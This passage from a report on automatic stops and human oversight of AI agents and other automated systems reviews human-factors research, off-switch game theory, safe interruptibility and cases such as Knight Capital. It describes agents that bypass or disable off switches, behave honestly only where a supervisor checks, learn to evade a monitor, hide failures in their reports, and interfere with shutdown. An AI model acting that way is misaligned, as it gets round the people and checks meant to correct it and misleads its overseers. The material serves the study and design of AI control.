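*Always-On Agents* identifies two dangers of such restarts. The agent may repeat an action, as with the 17 duplicate payments, or reuse an approval. Suppose a director approves a single $50,000 payment, and the last checkpoint was saved just before the agent made it. After the restart, the approval looks unused, and the agent pays again. Keeping a record of used approvals outside the checkpoint prevents this.

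An agent that only reads files can reasonably be restarted automatically after a network failure, because software can check that the network is back and repeating a read does no harm. But an agent that a monitor stopped for suspicious behaviour should wait for a person, since a new copy would probably have the same fault or read the same malicious instructions.

Restarting a whole fleet requires evidence about more than one vehicle or agent. Cruise kept its other cars on the road after the crash until California suspended its permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles, and Fortune (2023) reports that the driverless fleet was to get new software before resuming. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles without the update.

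The fleet had driven just over five million miles by then. If the true rate was one crash in 10 million miles, the chance of at least one by that point was about 39%. At one in 100 million, it was about 5%. The crash therefore fits the more pessimistic end of the range better, though a single event isn't enough to establish the rate. The update responded to a crash that engineers had analysed in detail, but making every car wait for a person after a collision would also help in crashes nobody has foreseen.

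## What happens to the people left in charge of an automatic stop?

If a stopped agent or car has to wait for a person, that person must work out what it was doing and whether it can safely continue. Someone also has to notice when the automatic stop should have fired and didn't. Both jobs come up rarely when the automation works well, so people get little practice at them.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants, such as chemical plants. She wrote that designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

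The skills needed to take over fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner again, and must take over when something is already wrong with the plant. They may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

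People also forget knowledge they don't use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation wouldn't get that training. Similarly, many of the engineers who now supervise AI agents have moved databases themselves, but their successors may only have watched agents do it.

Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, however, Vasta and Biondi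 (2025) call earlier findings on partly automated cars mixed, with some studies showing a marked increase in glances away from the road.

Bainbridge recommended automatic stops wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and for failures that develop within seconds. A manual shutdown is suitable only when the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. By that standard, a deletion that takes nine seconds needs an automatic stop.

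### Does more automation leave people worse prepared?

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument. Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more of the work within a stage of the task, or if it extended to later stages.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
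|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Second task after the automation breaks down | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation correlated with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance once people had to do the task themselves. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by which differences were statistically significant, so the correlations reflect how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how large the differences were.

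The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. For an AI monitor, this is the difference between flagging a command and pausing the agent. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both. This is weak evidence for a design rule, even one that fits Bainbridge's argument well.

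Most of the 18 experiments also used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and didn't find the trade-off. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that the degree of automation had no effect there but deny that the study was a proper test. Three of the four people who wrote this reply also wrote the meta-analysis. In answer to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict how people will perform in a complex system.

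One possible reason the results differ is that nuclear operators regularly rehearse faults in simulators. People who supervise AI agents often have to understand a complex system without such training, so neither students nor nuclear operators are a close match for them.

### When people stop believing the alarm

Psychologists use "compliance" to mean acting because an alarm sounds, and "reliance" to mean attending to other things because it is silent. One might expect false triggers to reduce only compliance, and missed triggers to reduce only reliance.

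Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), the technical report behind their 2007 journal article. The students had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. They also had to press a key when the gauge went out of range, which happened in 40 of the 80 test trials.

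One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials that had no failure. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew beforehand which kind of mistake to expect.

| Alarm | Average response to a failure | Response when the alarm correctly sounded |
|---|---|---|
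| None | 0.82 seconds | – |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| Many false triggers | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds |
| Many missed triggers | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

Students whose alarm often sounded falsely responded more slowly than students with no alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge before believing it. They also relied on the alarm less. When it stayed silent, they did worse at the joystick task than the group with the perfect alarm, even though silence always meant that nothing was wrong. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false triggers damage people's general trust more than misses do, because people notice a false trigger at once but may not notice a miss. The groups had only about eight students each, and the two faulty alarms didn't differ significantly in their effect on the joystick task.

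Students whose alarm missed most failures caught 95% of those misses themselves. Students in Skitka's flight simulator, whose aid missed few events, overlooked about 41% of its misses, probably because they had less reason to keep checking. People watch more closely when they know an alarm is bad, so improving a monitor may reduce the number of misses but make people less likely to catch each one.

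AI monitors may combine both problems. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, then at the error rates Anthropic published in March, only about 2% of auto mode's blocks are correct, compared with 56% of the alarms in the third group. But more than 99.99% of the actions it allows are safe. Given those odds, a reviewer could reasonably doubt every block and ignore every allowed action, but that reviewer would add very little protection.

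### How long does it take to take over?

Much of the evidence on taking over from automation comes from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner, on average, when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They took longer if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

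Conditions that slowed the average driver also made takeover times vary more between drivers. Suppose drivers take 3 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and a distracting task doubles both figures. A designer who allows two standard deviations above the average would have to raise the time limit from 6 seconds to 12. Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that these are averages and that collisions come from the unusually slow cases. The researchers measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. An engineer can likewise press "pause" within a second and then make a bad decision about what to do next.

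People take longer to regain an understanding of the situation than to regain control. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. OpenAI's responders have 30 minutes to rule out a severe alert before they should pause the activity, and they may need most of that time to learn what the agents have been doing.

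Automation can also hide a problem until the handover. Bainbridge warned that a control system may compensate for a growing fault until it no longer can. The lawyer Htin gives the example of the 2021 Sriwijaya Air crash in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. The system controlling engine thrust malfunctioned, and the pilots didn't monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they knew too little about the plane's state to recover. An AI agent can similarly hide trouble if it keeps working around errors without reporting them.

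#### What should a handover message include?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that a person supervising an agent has to keep track of its goal, its plan, what it has done and what it is doing now. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 reported incidents and concluded that what people could know, see, stop and undo depended on how a company had deployed the agent, as well as on the model. The reports can't show how common such incidents are, but they suggest what people lacked when they needed to step in.

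If a monitor had paused PocketOS's agent, a useful message to the engineer might have included:

- what the monitor stopped, and whether any part of the command had already run;
- what "3d2c42fb" refers to, in plain words, and where its backups are;
- what the user had asked for, and what the agent had changed so far, including failed attempts;
- what is still running, and which changes the engineer can undo;
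- how long the engineer has to decide, and what happens if they don't answer.

The message should draw on the log instead of the agent's own account, because agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports. This list is an inference from the two papers and would need testing with engineers under time pressure.

### Do people supervise agents better with experience?

Some changes with experience appear in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers a period when Claude Code still asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes,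 asks a question or gets interrupted.)

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of approving each step. The Decoder, a technology news site, concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are defensible, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without interruption.

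Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Their turns may also be longer. If their turns last twice as long as a beginner's, interrupting 9% of turns means fewer interruptions per hour than a beginner who interrupts 5%. Beginners who approve each action can also reject one without interrupting the agent, so the rise in interruptions may partly replace rejections. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

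People most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked, which accounted for 32% of cases. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the five most common reasons. However, Claude itself sorted the reasons, and some corrections may have prevented harm. The study doesn't show how often people should have interrupted.

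People were also less involved when agents built by Anthropic's customers worked on complex tasks. They were involved in some way in 67% of actions on those tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise agents gradually lose the attention, judgement and expertise they need to do it, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Approvals from tired reviewers might also become training data that rewards agents for plans that are easy to skim.

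Their position paper relies mostly on indirect evidence. For example, it cites early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, developers' own reports that checking an agent's work is mind-numbing, and research in which developers trusted an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do. These findings make the claim plausible. A direct test would measure how well the same people catch planted errors before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work themselves.

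One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that need the user's authorisation. This difference makes supervising an agent harder, but it doesn't mean people can't learn to do it. Anthropic's data suggest that users change how they supervise agents, but don't show whether the change makes anyone safer.

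### Who gets the blame?

In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Htin's main example is the Uber crash in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the car's operator with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

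The operator was partly to blame, but Uber had given her a job that was mostly passive watching, with software that warned her too late. If people can't stay attentive in such a job, a company that employs enough of them should expect some to look away.

Htin also describes social workers who use software to assess risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow the software and it discriminates. An engineer who reviews paused agents could be in the same position, blamed for the accident if they release a dangerous agent or for the delay if they hold a harmless one. Fear of blame may influence the decision more than the evidence does. A company could reduce this pressure by recording what the engineer saw and how much time they had.

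Htin wants courts to examine the company's choices as well, using a test from US negligence law called the Learned Hand formula. A party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose training costs $5,000 a year and would remove a 1% annual chance of a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so a company that skipped the training would be negligent. The 1% is hard to know, so Htin also proposes that companies report serious AI failures to a central database.

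### Which remedies work?

There is some direct evidence that practice helps. In the driving studies, people who had already taken over once did so faster the next time, though the studies don't show that the benefit lasts for months. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impossible. An engineer could similarly move a small database by hand every month and restore another from backup. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also noted that operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they learn least from ordinary work.

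The evidence for rotating people is indirect. If attention fades after half an hour, replacing the person watching should help. But a replacement who needs 15 minutes to understand the situation would spend half of a 30-minute shift catching up. Having each person arrive 15 minutes early would solve this, though it would take 50% more staff time. Rotation is therefore better suited to reviewing separate flagged actions than to following one long session.

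Planted test cases measure attention well, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed, but one person's score is imprecise. Somebody who catches 10 of 20 planted commands might have a true catch rate between about 30% and 70%. Mitchell and colleagues add that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge workers' performance instead of improving oversight.

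Test cases might also improve attention by making real danger seem less remote. In the example where 2% of blocks are correct, adding 400 planted commands that the monitor correctly blocks would raise that share to about 11%. A company would need other test cases, which the monitor is set to let through, to find out whether anyone catches the commands it misses. Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate, so too many of these cases could backfire.

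Another remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the monitor's verdict. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this so that the verdict doesn't influence the reviewer. They cite research on similar techniques that make people think before accepting a computer's advice, and report early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

The extra work can also do harm. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Recording a judgement first therefore makes more sense for a decision such as whether to restart a stopped agent than for hundreds of routine commands. It can't help when the monitor misses a danger, because then nobody asks the reviewer for a judgement.

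## Could an automatic stop change how the AI system behaves?

An AI system may adapt to an automatic stop, just as people respond to one by trusting it too much, doubting it or switching it off. Stopping an agent usually prevents it from reaching its goal, so an agent that plans ahead may have a reason to avoid or disable the stop, even if nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Most of the theory on this problem uses mathematical models of idealised agents.

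### When does waiting for permission pay?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that works for one person. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to that person. It aims to do what is best for them, but it doesn't know *U*, which may be negative. It can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

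A rational person who knows *U* allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. U+ is the size of the gain if the action is good and zero otherwise, and U− is the size of the loss if the action is bad and zero otherwise. E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. Acting at once is worth E[U+] − E[U−], while waiting is worth E[U+]. Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting at once, and it is worth more whenever the robot thinks the action might be bad.

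A robot's incentive to let a person switch it off depends on its uncertainty about *U*, the value of its action to that person. If the robot has no uncertainty about *U*, the person can't improve on its decision and might make it worse. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Now suppose a trigger replaces the person. The paper doesn't work out this case, but its general formula covers any rule for stopping, so the extension is short. If the trigger wrongly stops a share *a* of good actions and misses a share *b* of bad ones, however large the gain or loss, waiting is worth

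(1 − *a*)E[U+] − *b*E[U−].

For example, let an action be worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Then E[U+] is 9 and E[U−] is 5.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 4 |
| Waits for a perfect judge | 9 |
| Waits for a trigger with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.2 | 7.55 |
| Waits for a trigger with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2 | 3.5 |

Waiting is better than acting as long as *a*E[U+] is less than (1 − *b*)E[U−], so that false triggers lose less expected utility than correct ones save. If the trigger misses 20% of bad actions, waiting is no longer better once *a* exceeds about 0.44.

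An overconfident robot would start bypassing the trigger much sooner. Suppose it puts the chance of a bad action at 1% when the true chance is 10%. It then estimates that acting is worth 9.4 and waiting for the better trigger about 9.3, so it bypasses the trigger, even though waiting would have raised the true value from 4 to 7.55. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants isn't a good remedy, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful.

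How much an agent loses from a false trigger also matters. In this game, the agent can't retry a stopped action. An agent that can try again loses much less, so waiting can be worthwhile even when false triggers are common. Harsh responses, such as ending the session, give the agent more reason to avoid the trigger.

The formula treats all good actions alike and all bad actions alike. In their model of an imperfect person, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that mistakes happen mostly when little is at stake, which may not be true of a classifier. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes.

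Another limitation is that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. AI agents usually do have other sources, such as files and search engines.

### How stops can bias learning

The robot in the off-switch game reasons about a single decision. Many AI systems also learn from rewards by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and repeated stops can affect what they learn.

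*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot may learn to stay inside, even though its owner still considers the outdoor work more important.

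Whether an automatic stop changes how the AI system behaves depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate Q(*s*, *x*) of how much reward follows from taking action *x* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target calculated from the reward just received, *r*, the new situation, *s*′, and a factor below 1, *g*, that discounts later rewards.

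- **Q-learning:** the target is *r* + *g* × the highest Q(*s*′, *x*′) over all possible next actions *x*′.
- **Sarsa:** the target is *r* + *g* × Q(*s*′, *x*′), where *x*′ is the action the robot actually takes next.

Once the robot is outside, carrying a box from there is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0, ignoring the discount. Q-learning values the trip at 1 even if a person then forces a shutdown, because it uses the value of the best action available. Sarsa includes the forced shutdowns, which happen half the time, so its estimate settles at about 0.5. As a result, the robot keeps going outside under Q-learning but stays in under Sarsa.

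Orseau and Armstrong call an algorithm safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning meets this definition under certain conditions, and show that Sarsa does too after a small change.

Ignoring the stops is useful when they won't exist later. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) gives the example of a Mars rover in training on Earth. Staff can switch it off and carry it back whenever it leaves the test area, but nobody can do that on Mars.

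### When the stop follows a fixed rule

Orseau and Armstrong's definition also covers automatic triggers, such as one that fires when a robot reaches the edge of a cliff. But a trigger that always fires there can prevent learning, because the robot never finds out what its other actions would have led to. Their proof therefore needs a trigger that sometimes lets the robot continue, though less and less often.

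One schedule proven sufficient sets the chance of letting the robot continue at step *t* to a constant divided by log *t*. With a constant of 1 and the natural logarithm, that chance is about 14% after 1,000 steps and still about 7% after a million. A smaller constant reduces the chance but never to zero, which is acceptable in a simulation but not at a real cliff.

An agent can also learn a fixed rule. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested this with an agent that chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and gets the other option one time in ten. In simulation, the agent receives a reward of 0 for completing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions)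 in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

The table gives the behaviour each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs. The average rewards follow from the rules of the test.

| Algorithm | Preferred place | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
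| Sarsa, changed to ignore stops | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

An evolution strategy, which tries many variations of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward, found a policy that behaved well exactly where the supervisor was checking. An honest agent that preferred reality would have averaged only 1.8.

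Langlois and Everitt say the two lowest-scoring agents are arguably the most preferable, because their repeated attempts to cheat reveal the flaw in the scoring. They also mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. So if an automatic stop triggers less often, the agent may have become safer or may have learned what the trigger misses.

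The choice of algorithm involves another trade-off, because an algorithm that ignores outside changes to its actions can also ignore damage to itself. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a small test in which an agent can step on a button that disables its off switch. In Langlois and Everitt's version, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the button alone, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch. In a second test, the agent could drink whisky that made its later movements partly random. The two algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the other two did not.

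### When the agent knows more than its judge

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

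| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Bypassing the user for legacy code is therefore optimal, even though both have the same goal and the user is perfectly rational.

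If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could approve just the two good combinations, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it observes never loses by deferring. But giving the user only some of the missing information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three operating-system versions, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number, but when the user can see the whole number, the best policy is to run one of the two kinds of code without asking.

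These results assume that asking doesn't lower the payoff, that there is only one decision, and that both sides share a goal and know the rules of the game. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in practice. Skipping the question also produces the better outcome here, as measured by the payoffs. The danger is that real payoffs may leave out something the user cares about.

In this theory, an agent that observes everything its judge observes loses nothing by never deferring. An ideal agent would therefore have no use for a trigger whose monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's own commands, because the agent already has that information. Such a monitor is useful if the agent has the wrong goal or reasons badly, but the theory rules out both. A monitor with its own information, such as a list of live databases, would help even an ideal agent.

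### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a different approach, which others had also discussed. The AI system's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its second goal is to do a useful task. The system does the task while it is too weak to reach its off switch, but if it becomes dangerously capable, it can reach the switch and shuts itself down.

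The design puts a weak sandbox inside one that is as strong as possible, with the switch between them. The inner sandbox is weak on purpose, so that any worrying ability provides a way out. For instance, a single visit to a particular website could open it, so a system that gained unrestricted internet access could shut down at once. Solving puzzles about what other people are thinking could also open it, which would provide a way out for a system able to manipulate people.

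Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous system, based on four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system that can escape but isn't yet dangerous, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
3. That system immediately escapes and presses the switch.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

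Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and uses the proof to expose the difficulties. The first requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability. The second fails if abilities improve in a large jump. The fourth may be the least realistic, because developers who want the useful task done have a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox after each shutdown, much as users have a reason to disable a monitor that interrupts them too often.

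The third assumption can also fail. The system might delay its shutdown to make sure the shutdown succeeds, changing the world around it in the meantime, or it might first help similar systems shut down. A sudden shutdown could also harm people who had come to depend on the system. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves.

### What the models leave out

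A company can't simply give a language model one of these goals. Conitzer points out that a prompt is only one influence on a model's output. If earlier training taught the model to complete every objective, it might finish the useful task before shutting down, even when instructed to shut down quickly. The off-switch game also assumes an agent with a consistent estimate of *U*, but a language model has no such estimate that its developers can read or adjust.

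The learning results also apply poorly to language models. Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent faces a finite set of situations and tries every action in each one infinitely often. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model directly to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Leike and colleagues class these methods as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes fix this. When many agents learn together, interruptions may also change the behaviour they learn as a group, according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

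Most deployed models don't update after every action, so blocking a command usually doesn't change the model. It could later, if the company trains on records of blocked sessions. Within a session, however, the agent can read the refusal and immediately try another command. Neither the Q-learning result nor the Sarsa result covers that kind of adaptation. The experiments in which language models interfered with a shutdown are more direct evidence of what such models can do, but they don't show what models would learn from months of training alongside a particular monitor.

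To test whether an agent has just learned to avoid being flagged, a company could keep a second, different monitor out of training. Suppose each monitor flags 100 of 10,000 actions before training. If the first flags only 10 of 10,000 afterward and the second still flags 90, the agent has probably learned to avoid the first monitor without becoming much safer.

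## Which interventions should be automatic, and what do the rules require?

A person can prevent harm only if there is time to act. Let *D* be the time it takes to detect a problem, *R* the time a person needs to notice the alert, understand it and decide, and *X* the time it takes to carry out the stop. If the harm comes a time *H* after the problem begins, the stop works only when

*D* + *R* + *X* < *H*.

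An automatic stop replaces *R* with the short time a program needs to apply a rule. When a person has to respond, the time budget must be long enough for slow responders as well as average ones, as it must for drivers taking over a car.

When harm builds up gradually, there is no single deadline, and *D* + *R* + *X* determines how much damage happens before the stop. A designer can also lengthen *H*, for example with an approval prompt or a delay like Railway's.

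### A trading error that lasted 45 minutes

In late July 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, old code on that server kept sending orders because it didn't register when a customer's order had been filled. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2013 order against the firm, Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, after ending up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and selling $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

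That loss averages about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes. Suppose software raises an alert after 5 seconds, a person takes three minutes to decide, and cancelling the orders takes another 5 seconds. At that rate, the loss would be about $32 million. Without the three-minute decision, it would be about $1.7 million. Real losses don't build up this evenly, but the person's decision takes 180 of the 190 seconds in this example.

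More time might not have helped Knight much. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no software enforced it. At the average rate, the account would have passed that limit within the first second.

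This is a good case for an automatic stop. A program can tell whether a position exceeds $2 million without knowing anyone's intentions, and Knight had the right to block its own orders. A mistaken stop would usually make the firm miss some trades. It could do more damage if the firm had bought shares but not yet made the sale meant to offset the risk, so the limit should still allow orders that reduce the position.

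### A lending model that drifts for months

Suppose a bank's model assesses 2,000 loan applications a week, including 200 from self-employed people, and normally refuses 40 of those 200. As its income data slowly go out of date, it wrongly refuses one extra self-employed applicant in the first week, two in the second, and so on. These numbers are invented.

Chance alone gives the weekly count of refusals a standard deviation of about 6, so the bank sets its alarm at 57, three standard deviations above the usual count. The alarm has about an even chance of sounding by week 11, when the model has wrongly refused 66 people. If staff take two more weeks to find the cause, the model wrongly refuses another 25.

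Stopping the whole model as soon as the alarm sounds would prevent those 25 refusals but delay 4,000 applications. Detecting the drift four weeks earlier would prevent 46 refusals, even if staff still took two weeks to investigate. Most of the harm here comes from *D*, so the bank should spend its money on better detection.

As a milder intervention, software could respond to the alarm by holding only the refusals of self-employed applicants and passing them to a person. That would mean about 105 reviews over the two weeks, and nobody else would have to wait. The bank can reverse a wrong refusal later by offering the loan, though by then the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy.

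The model may also be right, since a recession could have left more self-employed people unable to repay. Somebody has to find out why refusals have risen, and whether the bank's policy and discrimination law allow the difference. The alarm and the temporary hold can be automatic, but a person who can be held accountable should decide how to treat these applicants.

### Authority to stop other people's systems

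The wider the effects of a stop, the more it matters who orders it. Perez divides any stop into four parts:

- **Technical affordances:** what can be stopped, where, how quickly, and with what side effects.
- **Interruption authority:** who may stop it, and over whose objection.
- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence is enough.
- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting the stop.

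His example is the US government's order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic had the technical means to cut off access, but the other three parts were in dispute. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. A faster trigger would not have settled who was right.

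A company doesn't need anyone's permission to let software pause its own agent for ten minutes. But a stop that takes away a service used by hundreds of millions of people would cause enormous disruption, and the people affected have a claim to know who decided and why. Under the cost rule for thresholds, such a stop also needs much stronger evidence than a short pause.

### Stop first, or settle the person's job first?

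When harm is fast, an obvious policy is to stop the system first and then call a person. Much of the case for this policy comes from Perez, who finds that existing institutions are good at stopping systems once harm is visible, but weak against catastrophic harms that unfold too quickly for a court or agency to build a record. In the trading example, stopping first saves about $30 million.

However, stopping can also cause harm, as when a chemical plant loses its cooling, and Perez adds that halting one train affects others on the network. He wants the law to weigh the risk of stopping too much as well as the risk of stopping too little. So stopping first is safe only if somebody has already worked out what state the stop will leave the system in. Perhaps nobody has done that for a new kind of agent connected to dozens of services.

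In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, keep things running when the system fails, explain decisions, protect people's dignity, take responsibility, or just slow the process down. These jobs need different conditions, and a rule that only requires "human review" doesn't provide for them. At the bank, a reviewer who corrects errors needs the applicant's records and enough time, while one who explains refusals also needs to know how the model reached them.

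But companies keep people in charge partly for events that nobody foresaw, and a precise job description can't cover those. The professors do include resilience among the roles, but a duty to cope with surprises is much harder to write in testable form than a duty to check income records. A company that specifies roles carefully may therefore staff only the predictable ones.

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods warn against automated systems that can act powerfully on their own, misread the situation, and give people little indication of what they are doing. MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the 737 Max's nose down because of one false reading, fits this description. An automatic stop with access to every agent in a company could be as dangerous.

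However, strong automation sometimes works because it acts without waiting for a person. A warning from Auto GCAS would not have helped a pilot who had passed out.

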